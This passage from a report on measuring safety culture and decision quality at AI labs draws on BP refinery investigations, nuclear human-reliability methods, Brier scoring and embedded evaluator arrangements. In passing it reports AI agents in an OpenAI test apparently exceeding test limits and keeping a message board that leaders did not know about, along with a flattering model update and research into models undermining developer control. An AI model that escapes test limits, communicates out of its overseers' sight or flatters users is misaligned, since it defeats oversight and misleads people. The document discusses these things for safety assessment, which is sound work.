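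Neither link is strong. If climate and injuries both follow bell curves, an organisation with a below-average climate has about a 58% chance of above-average injuries later, where 50% would mean no link. A regulator could reasonably inspect organisations with poor scores first, but a good score would be weak grounds for skipping an inspection.

Beus and colleagues also found that the link looked stronger when the survey included questions that weren't really about climate, and weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Of the survey topics, workers' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

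Even when workers are surveyed before injuries are counted, something else may explain the link between the two. Old equipment at a refinery, for example, may make workers unhappy this year and cause more injuries next year, and raising survey scores wouldn't remove that cause. An experiment can avoid this problem. Zohar and Polachek (2014) gave a randomly chosen group of factory supervisors two feedback sessions on how they talked to workers about safety and output. Their teams improved in both safety climate and separate safety audits, while the other teams made no such gains. The experiment was too short to show whether serious accidents became rarer.

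Nuclear power is closer to AI in that its worst accidents are too rare to use as a measure of safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 63 US nuclear sites and compared the answers with other measures of how safely each plant ran. Plants with better survey results tended to do better on some of these measures, both in the same year and in the year after, but this does not show that a survey can predict a disaster.

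### Why a single number misleads

*Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher error rates. The rates varied about tenfold between units.

She suspected that the better-led teams were just more willing to discuss their errors. To check, another researcher observed the units and interviewed staff without knowing the error rates or survey results. He ranked the units by how openly people talked about mistakes, and the more open units had more detected errors. In the least open units, nurses feared the consequences of admitting a mistake. With only eight units, the study can't show how common this pattern is, and it doesn't show how many errors each unit actually made.

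Suppose one team makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 20%. The first reports 16 and the second 6, so a manager who looks only at reports would wrongly think the second team makes fewer errors. Similarly, if reports to an AI lab's internal safety channel fell from 30 a month to 10, its models may have improved, its staff may have become afraid to report problems, or everyone may have been too busy with a launch to report anything. The lab would need to compare the reports with something that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report, such as a random sample of old test records.

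Company averages also hide problems. In a lab with ten teams of ten people, if nine teams average 6 out of 7 for psychological safety and the tenth averages 2, the company's average is 5.6, which looks healthy. But if the tenth team tests models before release, its low score could matter more than the other teams' high ones. Some of its members may also not answer because they don't trust the survey to be anonymous. If only four do, the company's average rises to 5.8 because fewer low scores are counted.

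Publishing results for each team would solve this, but in a team of four, a manager could guess who gave the low score. Many employers therefore don't report results for very small groups, which could exclude safety teams at AI labs because they can be small. An outside body could hold the answers and tell the lab's directors about a bad result without showing them individual scores, though in a team of four even that might identify someone.

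### The Baker Panel at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that operators in the unit had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

A few months earlier, consultants had surveyed more than 1,000 people at the refinery and interviewed about 100. They warned BP that workers were unusually afraid of dying on the job. The consultants had identified the right problem, but the refinery did not become safe in time.

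After the explosion, the Board urged BP to set up an independent panel, which former US secretary of state James Baker chaired. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) covers all five of BP's US refineries. The panel combined several methods.

More than 7,000 people answered the panel's survey of BP refineries. Because everyone answered the same questions, the panel could compare refineries and types of job, and it found differences that a single score for BP would have hidden. Cherry Point in Washington State did well, while Texas City and Toledo did much worse. Managers often had a more positive view than the people who ran the equipment.

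The survey couldn't explain these differences, so the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, from hourly workers to top executives, and held public meetings near the refineries. Interviews let people raise problems that nobody had thought to ask about. The panel concluded, for instance, that head office had sent the refineries so many new programmes that staff were overloaded. It also found that operators and maintenance workers sometimes worked a lot of overtime, which could make accidents more likely.

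Technical experts then visited each refinery to see whether people's impressions matched the equipment and working practices. They found that none of the five refineries consistently followed BP's own safety standards. BP's documents showed that earlier audits and inspections had identified hazards, which BP had sometimes failed to fix promptly. Without the documents, the panel couldn't have told whether BP was unaware of these hazards or had known about them and been slow to act.

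The panel also explained that BP's executives had taken an improving rate of injuries such as falls and cuts as a sign that the risk of explosions was under control. An AI lab could make the same error by taking a low rate of rude chatbot answers as a sign that its agents won't break out of their test environments.

Reviewers in the nuclear industry also observe people at work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends observation alongside surveys, interviews, focus groups and document reviews. At an AI lab, an observer in a meeting about a model release could note whether anyone disagreed with the most senior person, and what happened next. People may behave better when someone is watching, which is one reason to compare what they do with what they say in private.

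A thorough assessment doesn't guarantee that a company will change. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people at a well BP operated. The Baker Panel had assessed only BP's refineries, so it can't be blamed for missing the danger, but its lessons evidently hadn't protected the rest of the company.

### What the EU code and the AI Safety Index cover

No outside panel has examined an AI lab in this way, but some existing schemes cover some of the same issues. The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, but Meta refused.

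Measure 8.3 of the code's safety chapter commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code gives examples of signs that a company has one, such as leaders setting the tone, staff being able to challenge decisions about serious risks, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking. Another is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns and aware of how to do so. A separate measure requires managers to make sure that the people responsible for serious risks have enough resources, including staff.

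The code therefore covers speaking up and staffing but doesn't mention hours or fatigue. Its signs of a healthy culture are only examples, so a company doesn't have to run a survey. If it does, the code doesn't require it to publish the results or use a tested questionnaire. The EU's AI Office may learn more than the public, because signatories send it reports on their models.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and record. Anthropic got a B for governance, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

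It helps to examine a company's record as well as its policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of its executives.

None of the 37 indicators measures workload or staffing, although the reviewers criticised xAI for having no evident safety team. The institute sent its questionnaire to companies, not their employees, and only five of the nine answered. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the Hugging Face breach or the dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. A lab where people were exhausted and afraid could still score well on governance if it had a well-written policy and no public scandal.

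### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their offices, closer to the labs' daily work. Apollo Research, which assesses models for dangerous behaviour, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that September. The paper argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is how a company responds when a model does something worrying, which depends a good deal on who is on duty and what they feel able to do.

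Anthropic went further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was getting "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public.

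METR is free to report on Anthropic's practices, so in principle it could describe a team too overloaded to review its alerts. But Reuters' account of the agreement doesn't mention workload, staffing or speaking up. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that AI companies let assessors interview staff in private. Reuters doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed to this.

Privacy matters because people may not criticise their managers in front of a colleague. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that labs and assessors discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams as they worked. This was meant to protect trade secrets, but staff would probably say less about fear or exhaustion with a colleague watching.

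METR's first major report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessors were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. That reason wouldn't apply to most facts about working hours or staff morale, so a report on working conditions might need fewer redactions. A lab might still want to hide those facts from people it hopes to hire.

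OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks all concern models and the tests and monitors for them:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its task as finding out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
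- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine the company's tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

None of them is responsible for assessing workload, staffing or whether people can speak up. The blogger thezvi points out that none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments either.

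They would also find it hard to learn about working conditions by chance. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who is afraid of managers is unlikely to come forward on those terms, and even less likely if Korbak is right that his former colleagues now fear talking to outsiders.

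Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule has some merit, since an employee may be mistaken, and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to an informal remark.

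A rule that Apollo can publish only what records support or OpenAI confirms suits some facts better than others. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team had one day to examine a suspicious result and that she was afraid to ask for more time. Dated records could confirm the one day. Her account may be the only evidence of her fear, so Apollo could publish that she was afraid only if OpenAI agreed it was true. The Baker Panel could publish what BP's workers thought of their managers, and its report would have been much weaker if BP had had to confirm each complaint.

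Transluce has a partial way around such limits. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI redacts the public version. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes about access. Directors could therefore learn things that the public can't, although Transluce is studying tests rather than staff. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the pilot.

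OpenAI answered the criticism by saying that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

A court may learn more about working conditions than the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest the allegation. But if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, without asking OpenAI to approve which employees they question.

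## Assessing the quality of judgement

Rested staff who speak freely can still make poor decisions, so assessors also need to examine the decisions themselves. Incidents alone are a poor guide because serious ones are rare and people judge a decision by how it turned out. No AI lab appears to have published a systematic assessment of its staff's judgement. The methods below come mostly from forecasting, nuclear power and aviation.

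### Writing down a decision before its outcome

A useful decision record states the evidence, the options, the estimated probability of trouble, any dissent and the reasons for the choice. In the earlier example, an engineer noticed that a model's written reasoning was missing in some runs. Her team's record might look like this:

- Evidence: reasoning missing in 4 of 50 runs, all on the hardest tasks. Nobody has yet asked about recent changes to the model's design.
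- Options: continue, pause for a day to check the logs, or continue with someone watching.
- Probability that the model is the cause, and not a logging fault: 10%.
- Dissent: one engineer puts it at 30% and would pause.
- Reasons: continue with someone watching, because the model has no internet access and a pause would cost a day.

A reviewer could criticise this decision without knowing what happened next. Asking about design changes might take five minutes, but nobody had done it. The decision also depends on the model having no internet access, which someone should have checked. To guard against outcome bias, a lab could collect a few dozen records of decisions, remove any mention of the results and ask people from another team to rate the decisions.

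OpenAI hasn't said how likely its on-call staff thought it was, after the alert of 27 June 2026, that the agents had gone beyond the limits of the test. Without a record of their estimate, outsiders can't tell whether the staff misread the evidence or accepted a risk they had recognised.

People may write records to protect themselves. If they expect lawyers to read a record, they may leave out dissent or write "some risk" instead of a number. They may also edit it later to make their judgement look better, so the lab should timestamp each record and lock it against changes. Records also take time to write, which is a reason to require them only for major decisions such as releases and restarts. But those records would miss warnings that nobody thought required a decision. The lab could catch some of these by reviewing a random sample of alerts that staff had closed.

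### Scoring forecasts

If records contain probabilities, a lab can compare them with what happened. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

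Suppose a reviewer gives each of 20 launches a 5% chance of a serious incident, and three launches have one. Each of those three adds 0.95², or 0.9025, and each of the other 17 adds 0.05², or 0.0025. The average squared error is 0.1375. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.1275, but 15% is the incident rate for these 20 launches, which was known only afterwards.

The reviewer seems to have been too optimistic, but may just have been unlucky. If the 5% estimate was right for every launch, and the launches were independent, three or more incidents would still occur about 7.5% of the time. Bad luck would be a very poor explanation for 15 incidents in 100 launches, since the chance of at least that many would be about 1 in 7,000. But a lab may take many years to make 100 major launches, and by then its models will have changed completely.

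A constant forecast also doesn't help anyone decide which launch to delay. Suppose another reviewer had given 40% to five launches, including the three that went wrong, and 5% to the other 15. Her score would be 0.072, much better than either constant forecast.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a reviewer believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*, the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²,

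which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Exaggerating in either direction makes her expected score worse. She can still improve her average by choosing easy questions. If the reviewer who scored 0.1375 also forecast a 0% chance of trouble for 20 trivial updates, and all went well, the score would halve. Comparisons between reviewers are therefore fair only if they forecast the same cases.

The score is also insensitive to small errors in low probabilities, which may be the errors that matter most for safety decisions. Someone who says 0% when the right answer is 2% adds only 0.0004 to their expected score, even though a team in the earlier example should pause at 2%.

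Another difficulty is that a cancelled launch has no outcome, so a reviewer whose warnings lead to cancellations will never learn whether those warnings were right. A lab could partly address this by asking questions it can settle within days, such as whether a second team will reproduce a strange result. An engineer could answer a hundred of these in a year. The scores would measure how well she judges everyday technical questions, though she might be worse at judging rare disasters.

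### Tests that don't wait for a disaster

A lab can also test reviewers on cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An AI lab could take the records from an old test in which an agent reached the internet, change the details and add them to a reviewer's ordinary work. The share of planted problems that reviewers catch measures how well they detect that kind of problem.

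The lab also needs to include harmless cases, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted problem. Suppose reviewers get 20 planted problems and 80 harmless cases. One reviewer catches 18 of the problems but also flags 40 harmless cases, while another catches 15 and flags four harmless cases. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the first reviewer does better on this test, with errors equivalent to 140 false alarms against 254. In real work, however, perhaps only 1% of cases are dangerous. The first reviewer would then do worse, because stopping work on half of all harmless cases would do more harm than the second reviewer's extra misses.

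Staff can game the test by warning each other or by learning what the planted cases look like. Frequent planted cases also make people more alert than usual, and people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. The worst outcome would be for an engineer to dismiss a real warning because she thinks it is a drill. To reduce that danger, the lab could keep planted cases out of its emergency alerts and reveal each one before anyone acts on it.

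Blind repeat reviews measure whether reviewers are consistent. A reviewer gets the same evidence again some months later, with names and dates changed, and isn't told it's a repeat. If she approves a model in March and rejects it on the same evidence in June, something other than the evidence affected at least one of her decisions. But someone who approves everything is perfectly consistent, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

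Several people can also judge the same case without consulting one another. Differences between their judgements show how much a decision depends on who is on duty. The rate of agreement can be misleading, because two reviewers who each approve 90% of cases at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Reviewers may also agree more often if they compare notes or guess what the boss would say, and people who agree may all be wrong.

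A version of this test could measure the effect of pressure. All reviewers would receive the same evidence, but a randomly chosen half would be told that the launch is tomorrow and the rest that it is a month away. Each would estimate the chance of serious trouble and say whether to pause. If reviewers told that the launch is tomorrow gave lower estimates, the deadline would have changed how they read the evidence. If they gave the same estimates but recommended a pause less often, the deadline would have made them willing to accept more risk. An imaginary deadline probably has less effect than a real one, so this test may understate the problem.

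### Estimating error rates with SPAR-H

Human reliability analysis estimates the chance of an error from the conditions of a task. Nuclear engineers use it to work out how likely an accident is. SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is one of the simplest methods. An analyst starts with an error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is going on) or 0.001 for an action, such as carrying out a written step. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including available time, stress, complexity, procedures and fitness for duty, and multiplies the starting rate by a number for each condition.

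Suppose a tired operator has to diagnose a fault quickly. In the method's 2005 manual, barely adequate time has a multiplier of 10, high stress 2 and degraded fitness 5. Together they multiply the error rate by 100, which would turn 0.01 into certain failure. When three or more conditions are bad, the manual therefore applies a correction:

0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) ≈ 0.50.

The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the probability can never exceed 1. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 100 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.50. If stress were normal, only two conditions would be bad and the correction wouldn't apply, so the probability would be 0.01 × 50, which is also 0.50. High stress would therefore seem to make almost no difference.

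The result does not mean that a tired engineer at an AI lab has a 50% chance of misreading an alert, because SPAR-H is for nuclear plants. Licensed operators there practise for known emergencies and have written procedures, and experts can usually agree afterwards on what the right response was. An engineer looking at new behaviour from a model may have none of these. SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for diagnosis without procedures would raise the estimate from 50% to 98%, which, taken literally, would mean that tired engineers almost never understand a new problem.

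The multipliers are also open to question. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the manual doesn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and try to explain it themselves. Multiplying them together can also count the same problem twice, since tiredness may itself cause stress.

### How well the predictions did

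The largest test of such methods took place at a nuclear simulator in Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, compared the predictions of 13 teams of analysts with the performance of 14 crews of licensed operators. The crews dealt with easy and difficult versions of simulated emergencies without knowing in advance what would happen. The people who analysed their performance hadn't seen the predictions.

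All 14 crews found and isolated a leaking steam generator in the ordinary case, but seven failed to complete the same task when some of the radiation readings were missing. Analysts often failed to predict differences like this. Their estimates of how likely crews were to fail at the same task varied widely, and some were far too low for the hardest tasks. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the risk.

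Two teams used SPAR-H and got different results, although both seemed to follow the manual. One treated most tasks as actions because the crews were following procedures, and it underestimated the risk in the hardest tasks. The other included diagnosis more often and didn't make this mistake. In the example of the tired operator, treating the task as an action would cut the estimate from 50% to about 9%. The crews' behaviour suggests that analysts should always include diagnosis. In one emergency, crews were so absorbed in a procedure for restoring the water supply that they didn't react to instruments showing the wrong water levels.

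The analysts also tended to assume that one failure would lead to another, but every crew that missed an early chance to start emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. New information can help people recover, so a lab that studies errors should also record how staff notice and correct them.

Fourteen crews are too few to check small probabilities. If the true failure rate for a task were 19%, all 14 would still succeed about 5% of the time. The study is therefore more informative about difficult tasks than easy ones. Its results also apply mainly to control rooms. A follow-up by the NRC at a US plant's simulator reached largely the same conclusions about the methods' strengths and weaknesses. The commission has since developed a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, and a working group has already recommended improvements to it in a report circulated by NRC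 staff (NRC, 2025).

An AI lab could still use the eight conditions as questions to ask before a major decision. For example, if someone noticed that the only person who understands the alert had been awake for 20 hours, the lab could call somebody else without quantifying the effect of fatigue.

### Coding accidents with HFACS

After an accident, investigators can sort its causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which came from aviation. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) extends it to every kind of military job. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use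 in transport.

OpenAI's restart of its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026 shows how the coding might work. The unsafe act would be restarting before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. One precondition was that the leaders handling the compromise didn't know about the agents' message board. Running the evaluations without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere could count as unsafe supervision, and unclear rules about restarts as an organisational influence. A lab could code many incidents this way to see whether the same weakness recurs.

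Coders can only work with what investigators recorded. Because OpenAI's account leaves out working hours, nobody could code fatigue as a cause, and a table based on accounts like this would show no cases of fatigue even if everyone involved had been exhausted. Having two people code each incident separately would show how much the results depend on the coder, though hindsight could bias both.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. It sorts causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as the tools an agent has) and cognitive errors, in which an agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly. The paper uses these cognitive terms to describe an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person. It recommends that developers keep detailed logs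 of what agents did and what changed between versions, because public reports rarely contain enough information to identify a cause.

Ezell and colleagues' scheme covers the agent's failures but not the decisions of the people responsible for it. They discuss the flattering GPT-4o update, for instance, as a problem with how OpenAI trained the model. An investigator would also need to record that expert testers felt uneasy and that OpenAI released the update anyway. A lab could code the agent's behaviour with their scheme and the staff's decisions with HFACS, using a single timeline so that investigators can see what people knew at each point.

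### A study that could link conditions to judgement

None of these methods alone can show that working conditions change decisions at AI labs. A study could do so by combining planted cases with a change in working conditions introduced to different teams at different times.

Suppose 24 review teams at one or more labs take part in a 48-week study. Every two weeks, each team gets a planted problem and a harmless case among its ordinary work. The change being tested might be a limit on hours before each release, with enough work removed that teams can keep to it. All the teams start on their usual schedule. A lottery then divides them into four groups of six, which switch to the new schedule in weeks 10, 20, 30 and 40.

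At any time between weeks 10 and 40, researchers could compare teams that have switched to shorter hours with teams that haven't. So if a new monitoring tool arrives in week 25 and helps everyone, it won't be mistaken for an effect of shorter hours. Staggering the change also lets every team switch eventually, and nobody has to work longer than they otherwise would.

Reviewers would rate their workload on the NASA index after each case and report their hours and sleep every week. These measures would show whether the new schedule had reduced the load. They could also suggest why it worked, for instance if the teams that gained the most sleep improved the most. That comparison would be weaker evidence, because the lottery sets when a team switches schedules but not how much its members sleep.

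The main result would be the share of planted problems that teams missed, alongside their false alarms on harmless cases. If the new schedule cut misses from 30% to 20%, the study would need about 580 planted problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty-four teams would receive 576 in 48 weeks. The study could need more, because results from the same team tend to be similar. Few labs may have 24 suitable teams, so several labs would probably have to take part.

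Managers could ruin the study by using the results in performance reviews, since teams would then put extra effort into anything that looked like a test. An outside group could hold the scores and give each lab only the overall result. The labs and researchers should also agree on the analysis in advance and commit to publishing it, because a lab has a reason to hide evidence that its launch schedule makes people miss warnings.

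A planted case can't reproduce the pressure of delaying a launch worth billions of dollars. Researchers could also collect the records of real release decisions during the study and ask people who don't know the outcome or the team's schedule to rate them. The study would include too few of these decisions for a precise comparison, but they would show whether teams that caught more planted problems also asked better questions about real launches.
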